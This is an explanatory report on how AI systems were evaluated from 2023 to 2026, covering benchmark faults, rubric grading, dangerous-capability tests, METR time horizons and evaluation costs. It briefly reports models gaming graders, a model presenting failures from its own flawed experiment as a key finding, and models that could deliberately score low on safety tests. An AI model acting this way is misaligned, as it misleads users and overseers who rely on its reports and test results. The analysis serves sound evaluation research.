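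The format can't be the whole explanation. In 2025 the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad graded complete AI proofs by the same criteria as human contestants' proofs, and the best AI systems reached the gold-medal standard. Models can also score poorly on questions with checkable answers. Burnham's team labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models in which step of the manual each part first appears. The answers are easy to grade and the task takes people well under half an hour, yet the best models scored only about 40%, probably because they are weaker at interpreting pictures.

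Models' skill also varies between subjects with checkable answers. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares models on indexes that combine many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

Unsolved problems offer a harder test of whether exam skill carries over to research. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) presents 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected as important and difficult. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With one attempt and a $300 budget per problem, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five.

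Nobody knew a solution to any of these problems, so the model could not have memorised one. The two proofs are strong evidence of mathematical ability. But the same model scored 98% on Tier 4 and 3% on these problems, so a nearly perfect exam score did not mean it could settle most open problems. Part of that gap comes from the extra work of writing proofs in Lean. For an earlier AI result on a different Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

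The evidence fits a combination of the two views. The exam scores reflect a real gain in solving difficult, well-defined problems, and the training method helps explain why it came so quickly. Burnham recommends that new reasoning tests give up at least one of four features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and problems that human experts can still solve better than AI. Each choice makes a test slower and more expensive to build, and a test without easy grading also needs another way to decide what counts as a good answer.

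## Grading long tasks with rubrics and test programs, 2023 to 2026

There are many good ways to repair a program or advise a patient, so a grader can't just compare the result with a single stored answer. Since 2023, researchers have often graded such work by running test programs on it or by writing a separate rubric for each task. Both methods still need experts to decide in advance what a good result must do or contain.

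### One SWE-bench problem, from bug report to hidden tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and discuss code. Each problem pairs a bug report or feature request with the change the project's developers made to resolve it.

One problem comes from Pylint, a set of tools for checking Python code, one of which draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, and asked for labels such as "a : String". The developers added the labels and wrote tests for them.

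A model receives the user's report and the code from before the repair. It edits the code without seeing the developers' solution or their tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two sets of tests that a program then runs on the edited code. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The other passes on the old code and should still pass after the edit, which shows that the edit has not broken other features. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

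In the Pylint problem, the developers put part of their solution in a new function called get_annotation, and their tests load it by name. That name doesn't appear in the user's report, so a model can produce correct diagrams and still fail because the tests stop with an error when they can't find the function.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI hired experienced software engineers to check 1,699 SWE-bench problems for overly specific tests, vague descriptions and tests whose results depended on the computer's setup. Three engineers reviewed each problem separately. OpenAI kept 500 problems and called them SWE-bench Verified. Developers of leading models soon routinely reported scores on it.

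By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models. The audit covered 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any faults they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

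| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the solution that the description doesn't give | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

The Pylint problem has the first kind of fault, and a problem from SymPy, a mathematics program, has the second. SymPy's developers fixed three bugs in one function at the same time. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

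The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that 59.4% of the whole benchmark was faulty, but OpenAI had audited only problems that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. One of them, from the web software Django, needed an option called edit_only that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1. A model that remembers later versions of a project can choose the same names as the project's developers, although it can sometimes guess them from the project's conventions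 too.

OpenAI looked for more direct signs of memorisation by having GPT-5 question three models about every problem, over 15 turns each. Given part of a sentence from one description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the developers' fix to Django's login code. Given only another problem's ID number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word from a third problem.

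The evidence against Claude is weaker than the evidence against the other two models. The lines it reproduced are ones that the repair deleted, so they were in the project's public code before the repair, and Claude could have learned them from there. GPT-5 also had access to the solutions when it generated the questions and might have revealed them, though a second judge model checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI published examples from all three models but didn't report how many problems each had memorised. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI may also have had a strategic interest, because contamination can make rivals' models look better. The case against the tests doesn't depend on any of this, since anyone can check that they require a name the description omits.

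### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic problems. By the time OpenAI audited that benchmark too, the best score on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes this second audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the surrounding code then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged problem.

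The agents and the researcher judged 200 problems broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

A score of 80.3% means the best model passed about 587 problems. Even if it passed every sound problem, it must also have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents rejected, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers rejected. Some broken problems are too easy to pass because their tests check only part of the request and accept an incomplete repair. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents found it in 4.1%.

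Test programs can grade any number of new solutions without an expert, but experts still need to check the tests more than once. Three engineers per problem missed many faults in the first screening, and the agents found fewer faults than the engineers did in the second audit.

### How a HealthBench rubric works

A program can't test medical advice in this way. For HealthBench, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI collected 5,000 health conversations and had 262 physicians write criteria for grading the next reply in each one. The 48,562 criteria are worth between −10 and 10 points each. Replies lose points for meeting negative criteria, which describe something harmful or unhelpful.

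score = points for all the criteria that the reply meets / total of the positive points

In one conversation, a user has found an elderly neighbour who is unresponsive but has a pulse. A shortened rubric of this kind might look as follows.

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Begins by telling the user to call emergency services | 10 | Yes |
| Explains how to check whether the person is breathing | 8 | Yes |
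| Describes how to position someone who is breathing | 7 | No |
| Suggests giving the person something to drink | −8 | No |
| Puts long background explanations before urgent steps | −6 | Yes |

The reply earns 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 of 25 possible points, or 48%. The physicians set the weights once, giving more points to calling for help than to positioning the neighbour, and the same weights apply to every later model.

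A judge model, GPT-4.1, is given the conversation and the reply and labels each criterion "met" or "not met". This is easier than choosing a score from 1 to 10, because the criteria already define good care. The researchers compared GPT-4.1's labels with physicians' labels on the same replies using macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that a judge can't score well by always giving the more common label. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. The researchers scored individual physicians against their colleagues in the same way, and GPT-4.1 scored higher than the average physician in five of the seven types of conversation.

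That result supports using a judge to apply criteria, at least where physicians often disagree. But the comparison covered only 34 criteria, which recur in many conversations and had been agreed to be important by several physicians. Physicians wrote most of the other criteria for one conversation each. The comparison also can't show whether a rubric leaves out something a patient needs to know.

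### PaperBench and weighted criteria

PaperBench, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), uses rubrics to grade a much longer task. An agent receives one of 20 machine-learning papers and has to write code that reproduces its results. The researchers wrote each rubric with the paper's authors. Each rubric divides the paper into smaller and smaller parts, until every item is small enough to mark as met or not. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 such items.

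Every part of the rubric has a weight, and its score is the weighted average of the items below it. Suppose a paper has three experiments with weights 1, 1 and 2. Each experiment has three items: the code is correct (weight 1), it runs (1), and its results match the paper (2). Matching the results of the third experiment then counts for (2/4) × (2/4), or a quarter of the total. An agent that writes correct code for all three experiments but never gets any of it to run scores 25%, although it has reproduced none of the paper's results.

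The judge, o3-mini, reached an F1 of 0.83 against human grading of the same items. That is accurate enough to spare experts a great deal of reading, but its mistakes can still favour one agent over another, so the general limits of judge models apply here too. Its accuracy also depends on how detailed the papers' authors made the rubric.

### GDPval's blind comparisons

Experts who write a rubric must anticipate everything that matters. In GDPval, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, professionals compare finished work instead. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, and the people who wrote them had an average of 14 years' experience. A task might call for a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan.

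Another professional from the same occupation sees the request and two results, one from a person and one from a model, without being told which is which, and decides whether one is better. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. At launch in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6%. With this method, the professional can catch a fault that no rubric mentions, such as a spreadsheet that is correct but unusable. OpenAI describes the method as expensive but increasingly necessary.

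OpenAI also trained an automated grader to predict the professionals' verdicts. It agreed with them in 66% of comparisons, while two professionals agreed with each other in 71%. OpenAI did not consider the grader reliable enough to replace them.

The 5-point difference understates what a panel of experts would add. If there are no ties and all graders make independent mistakes, two experts who agree 71% of the time are each right about 82% of the time, and the automated grader is right about 75% of the time. A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. Running the same automated grader three times adds little if it repeats its mistakes.

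### How rubrics fail

A rubric can miss a flaw that makes work unusable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The report could have received full marks on a rubric that awarded them for stating a clear finding and supporting it with data. To catch the mistake, someone has to check whether the finding comes from a fault in the experiment.

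Replies can also satisfy the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose. If the rubric for the unresponsive neighbour only required the reply to mention emergency services, a mention in the last sentence would earn all 10 points. Requiring the reply to begin with advice to call them prevents this, but experts have to foresee each such loophole separately.

Rubrics also tend to favour long replies, because each additional piece of advice may earn points. On HealthBench, physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored well below the leading models of 2025. The models may have given more complete advice, but physicians also write more briefly, and the scores alone don't show which explains the gap. Negative criteria reduce the advantage of long replies only if they penalise the kind of padding the model uses.

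Training can make these faults worse. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained a model to earn higher scores from a larger judge model, which graded its replies against rubrics. Its HealthBench results improved. Some of that improvement may be better advice, but the training would also reinforce any habit that raises the judge's scores without helping a patient. HealthBench also uses a rubric and a judge model, so it is poorly suited to distinguishing better advice from such habits. A blind comparison by physicians would be a better check.

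The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra, a leading model, seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is one writer's impression, but a hand-graded study from the same month also placed the model well below its main rival.

### Epoch AI grades models on its own work

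In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. People graded the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI was content to hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

As Hong and colleagues explain, meeting 65% of the criteria does not mean that a model is 65% of the way to automation. A person who submitted any of these results would have had it rejected or sent back for changes. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, the models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. Epoch AI had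 removed a simpler chart-making task from the test because the same model usually did it acceptably on the first attempt.

The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index avoids this averaging problem by counting only the freelance projects on which human evaluators judge an agent's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index was released, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. This success rate is easier to interpret than a score of 65% on a rubric, but it gives no credit for work that needs only a small correction.

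Epoch AI repeated its test with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

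The index relies on tasks that are easy to grade, while Epoch AI's own work also requires judgement about what to leave out and which result matters. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Two models can therefore be equally good at easily graded tasks and differ widely on work that requires judgement. The size of the gap is uncertain because hand grading limits the number of tasks. If one model did almost perfectly on two of 11 tasks and the other failed both completely, those two tasks alone would produce a gap of about 17 points.

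The models in the study rated their own output above better human work. If Epoch AI had used them as judges, their grades would have hidden some of the shortcomings that its staff found.

### TASTE and the judgement of research proposals

Choices about which research to pursue are even harder to grade, because nobody knows the outcome yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict experts' choices between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs that discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

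The researchers barely agreed at first. Baig and colleagues took proposals for the same question and compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Random choices would agree about half the time.

| Preferences | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Those with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Discussion did not improve agreement overall. It may have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions deserved strong confidence, but the rise from 59% to 68% is based on only about 70 comparisons in each group and could be due to chance.

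For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least 2 points apart, and they limited how often a proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person favored the same proposal 77% of the time, which serves as the estimate of human performance.

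The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen proposal 60% of the time. The others scored between about 41% and the mid-50s, no better than guessing. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so Fable 5's result is only about two standard errors above chance. It scored 17 points below people, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors, though the gap is somewhat less certain than that because many pairs share a proposal. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

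Some of the models' mistakes resemble giving credit for surface compliance. The instructions asked graders not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models did. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations were based on how well they answered it. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Reversing the order of two proposals also changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

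Fable 5 did better with more thinking, rising from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. A commenter on the online announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither the model nor the researchers had a fair chance, because the model used few tokens and the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. More time might have prevented some human disagreements, such as the 17% caused by someone misreading a proposal. It would have helped less with the 44% that came from different expectations about how AI systems behave or different views of what makes research valuable.

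These results don't support replacing experts with models, which did poorly even on pairs where people saw a clear difference. They also show that one expert is a weak standard. On the unfiltered pairs, a second researcher would have agreed with the first about as often as a coin toss would, so a model's disagreement with either of them would be weak evidence about its judgement.

An alternative is to run the research and score the results. In *TasteVal* (2026), models and experts designed experiments, and the best model's results scored above the expert baseline. Designing an experiment that works is a different skill from predicting which proposal an expert will like, and it can be tested without asking experts for their opinion. This method works only for research that yields a measurable result soon enough to be useful, and many questions in AI safety concern systems that don't exist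 yet.

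## Tests meant to rule out dangerous abilities, 2024 to 2026

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or automate AI research. They often choose a score that any model with the dangerous ability should reach, and treat a lower score as evidence that the model lacks it. Once models without the ability also reach that score, the test can no longer rule it out for them.

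### What low and high scores show

Suppose a biology test has 100 questions about why laboratory procedures fail, and experts expect any model that could guide a novice through dangerous work to score at least 60. Before the test, they estimate a 20% chance that a new model has this ability. If it does, it has a 95% chance of reaching 60. The conclusion they can draw from its score depends on how often models without the ability also reach 60.

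| Models without the ability that reach 60 | Chance of the ability after a score below 60 | Chance after a score of 60 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 70% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 32% |
| 90% | 11% | 21% |

In the last row, a high score barely changes the experts' estimate, which stays at about 20%. The score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but it gives no reassurance either. A low score would still be reassuring, but few new models get one. A model can score 60 without any practical ability if it has learned the textbook facts or seen the questions in training.

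Faults that lower scores matter more in these tests than in a ranking. If wrong labels cap even a perfect model's score at 75 and the safety limit is 80, that model appears safe. A model that refuses to answer, or deliberately does badly, also appears safe. To guard against misleadingly low scores, Anthropic also tests versions of the model without its safety training and counts the highest score that any version achieves, according to its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026).

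### What Anthropic used when its tests saturated

Biology was the first area in which Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model had crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities. Its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reports virology tasks, knowledge questions, expert testing and trials of how much the model helped people. The results could not rule out significant help from the model with biological weapons, so Anthropic released it under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3.

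By February 2026, tests of whether models could do AI research had the same problem. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The company could rule this out for models that scored below certain benchmark cutoffs, but Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those cutoffs. On a task that involves making a program run faster, its best result was a 427-fold speed-up. Anthropic had associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work.

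Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, mainly because of staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. According to the system card, none of the 16 believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate such a job, even with likely near-term improvements to the software around it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found this evidence weak. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that five of the 16 employees at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five, and one never directly answered the question. The most reassuring option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 40% chance within three months would have chosen the same answer as one who saw none.

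METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Evidence from use is helpful for a later review, but it can't help a developer decide whether to release a model.

Tests of hacking ability also reached their limits. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, notes that the model had saturated Anthropic's cyber evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that agents from the security firm Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 the firm considered those tests "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise this.

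Harder cyber tests can still distinguish between models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of these tests. But they no longer show that Mythos 5.1 is harmless. Anthropic gives only vetted users access to Mythos 5.1, while Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, has safeguards that block some cyber and biology requests.

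Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Anthropic has also argued from comparisons and trends. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) concludes that the model was no more capable than one the company had already assessed. Such a comparison saves work, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. Anthropic considered the risk from automated AI research low for Mythos 5.1, partly because the model's effect on the company's own research was in line with current trends.

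That conclusion dates from 1 September 2026. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration. The company based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models, so no test result triggered the decision.

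METR had investigated the same question with access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take much of this assessment on trust, since they can't rerun it as they could a public benchmark.

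### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the group's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, as the length of task that a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. Length means the time a human expert needs for the task, not the time the model spends on it. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

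For each model, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / ( 1 + (t / h)^β )

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit for Claude Opus 4.6 is close to h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. With those values, the model should complete 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 1.2 hours.

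To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

A simplified example shows why having so few long tasks leaves a wide interval. Suppose a model tries 31 tasks that each take people 12 hours, and completes about half. Its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be from 32% to 68%. With β at 0.6, those rates correspond to horizons of about 3.5 and 41 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the actual interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours.

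If a model completed every task, the estimate of its time horizon would have no upper limit. The UK AI Security Institute avoided this in one study by limiting each model to 2.5 million tokens. METR quotes the institute as saying that without the limit, success rates were so high that time horizons became "impossible to calculate". Such a limit helps to compare models, but it makes a rule-out test less convincing, because a well-funded attacker could let the model run for longer.

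Near the top of the suite, the estimate also depends heavily on METR's statistical choices. METR (2026) tested this on Opus 4.6 in March. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success improved the model's results but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to be shallow to allow for a few failures on easy tasks and could fall more steeply. Leaving out tasks with public descriptions reduced the horizon to about 7 hours, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. METR still considered the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

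In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR published results from an extended test suite on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

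Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because paying experts to spend weeks on each task is expensive. In the older suite, METR found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. At that level of accuracy, a task listed at 40 hours could take from 10 to 160 hours.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human times in METR's data. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Errors that affect every model equally don't change the trend, but they matter to a developer checking whether a model is below a fixed danger level.

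Increasing the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

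A long horizon on these tasks doesn't mean a model can do a week of ordinary work. METR compares its tasks to work given to a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is partly due to the different kinds of task.

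For this reason, METR added some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. As Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. They rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are too few of these tasks to establish a trend.

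### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that directly tested whether AI models help people do laboratory work. The trial ran from June to August 2025. The researchers assigned 77 novices to use AI models and 76 to use only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks, such as growing cells, that together resembled the steps needed to produce a virus.

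Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks, and the difference was not significant. But the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI help made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial could not rule out a substantial effect, because so few people finished. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the success rate.

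The result is still important, because models that scored well on biology questions did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But it applies only to the models of mid-2025. The paper appeared in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and can't show how much that model or its successors would help. A trial with novices also can't test whether a model could replace a rare expert, the ability behind Anthropic's higher biology threshold.

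### Precautions or a better test

One response to a saturated test is to apply stricter safeguards until new evidence shows that they are unnecessary. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. After Opus 4.5, it also promised a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model, so that its compliance would not depend on subjective judgements about whether the model had crossed the AI research threshold. The argument for this approach is that a saturated test no longer provides evidence of safety, and a replacement takes time to build and may soon saturate too. If precautions wait for the replacement, the model may be in use before anyone knows what it can do.

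The opposing argument is that a high score on a narrow test is weak evidence of danger. The novice trial supports this, as does METR's agreement that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research even though the tests were saturated. Safeguards also have drawbacks, and Anthropic acknowledges that those on Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests. On this view, developers should improve the measurements first. METR recommended larger and more neutrally worded staff surveys, with an answer option for a chance below 1%, and closer tracking of how efficiently developers turn computing power into better models.

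A developer can do both, so the disagreement is mainly about what to do in the meantime. The case for precautions is strongest when the possible harm is severe and the safeguards impose little burden and are easy to remove. It is weaker for measures that would stop legitimate research, especially if experts have other good reasons to think the model lacks the ability.

Anthropic's policy has partly moved away from single thresholds. The version adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling abilities in or out and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Such assessments can use evidence that no benchmark captures, but they are harder for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz agreed with releasing Opus 4.6 under Level 3 safeguards but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down.

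## What evaluation costs and when automation saves money, 2022 to 2026

Writing a benchmark's items is a one-off expense, but evaluators have to pay to run each new model and grade its answers. A judge model reduces only the cost of grading, so it saves little when most of the money goes on running the model being tested.

### What people cost

Crowdworkers are cheap per item. SQuAD's question writers earned $9 an hour, so a worker who wrote five questions in four minutes earned 12 cents per question. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the foundation paid people roughly $5 for each puzzle they solved in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of its test.

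Expert questions cost far more. The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam averaged $200 per question, although most questions won nothing.

When people grade answers, the price depends on their pay, the time they need and how many of them look at each item:

price per item = hourly pay × hours per judgement × number of raters

The pay rates in this table are assumptions, as are the times in the first three rows. The last row uses the four readers and the ten minutes per proposal from the TASTE study of research proposals.

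| Judgement | Hourly pay | Time | Raters | Price per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a picture match its prompt? | $15 | 20 seconds | 3 | $0.25 |
| Mark the errors in a translated passage | $40 | 3 minutes | 1 | $2 |
| Grade a reply to a medical question | $150 | 4 minutes | 2 | $20 |
| Score a research proposal | $100 | 10 minutes | 4 | $67 |

At $67 each, scoring TASTE's 135 proposals would cost about $9,000. Only 92 pairs of proposals were clear enough to use, so each usable pair would cost about $98, not counting the time the researchers spent discussing their scores.

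A rubric turns some of the repeated cost of grading into a one-off cost. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria. If a physician on $150 an hour needed three minutes for each, writing them would cost about $364,000. Paying physicians $20 a reply to grade all 5,000 replies directly would cost $100,000 per model. The rubric would therefore save money from the fourth model on, if the judge model applying it is cheap and grades about as well as the physicians.

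### Running the model

In 2022, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* put 30 models through 42 kinds of test. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the site of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, testing one commercial model cost between $85 and $10,926. The whole study cost roughly $100,000, including computing time for the open models. Developers also test unfinished models. The research group EleutherAI published 2,464 saved versions of its Pythia models from different points in training, and testing every version of a small model can cost more than training it.

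Reasoning models cost more to test because they generate many tokens before they answer. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* gives figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. On seven popular benchmarks, GPT-4o generated about 5.5 million tokens and cost $109 to test, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 generated 44 million and cost $2,767. o1 generated eight times as many tokens but cost 25 times as much, because each token was also more expensive. The company spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models and $2,400 testing more than 80 others.

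ARC Prize's December 2024 test of an early version of o3 is the best-known example of extreme evaluation costs. The test used 100 unpublished puzzles. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 solved 75.7% at $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle, or $456,000 in all. The larger run solved about 12 more puzzles, at an added cost of roughly $38,000 each.

Estimates of that run's cost vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites about $3,000 per task, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reported a later estimate ten times as high. The estimates changed because OpenAI had not set a price for this version of o3, so ARC Prize used the prices of other models. The run used 5.7 billion tokens, and ARC Prize's current figure assumes $80 per million. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*,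 ARC Prize now excludes from its public ranking any system that costs $10,000 or more to run.

### What agents cost to test

An agent may call a model dozens of times during one task, and each call can include the whole history so far. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. Its 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each.

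Costs varied widely around that average. On average, running one agent cost $13 on the cheapest benchmark and more than $450 on the most expensive, Online Mind2Web. The researchers didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000.

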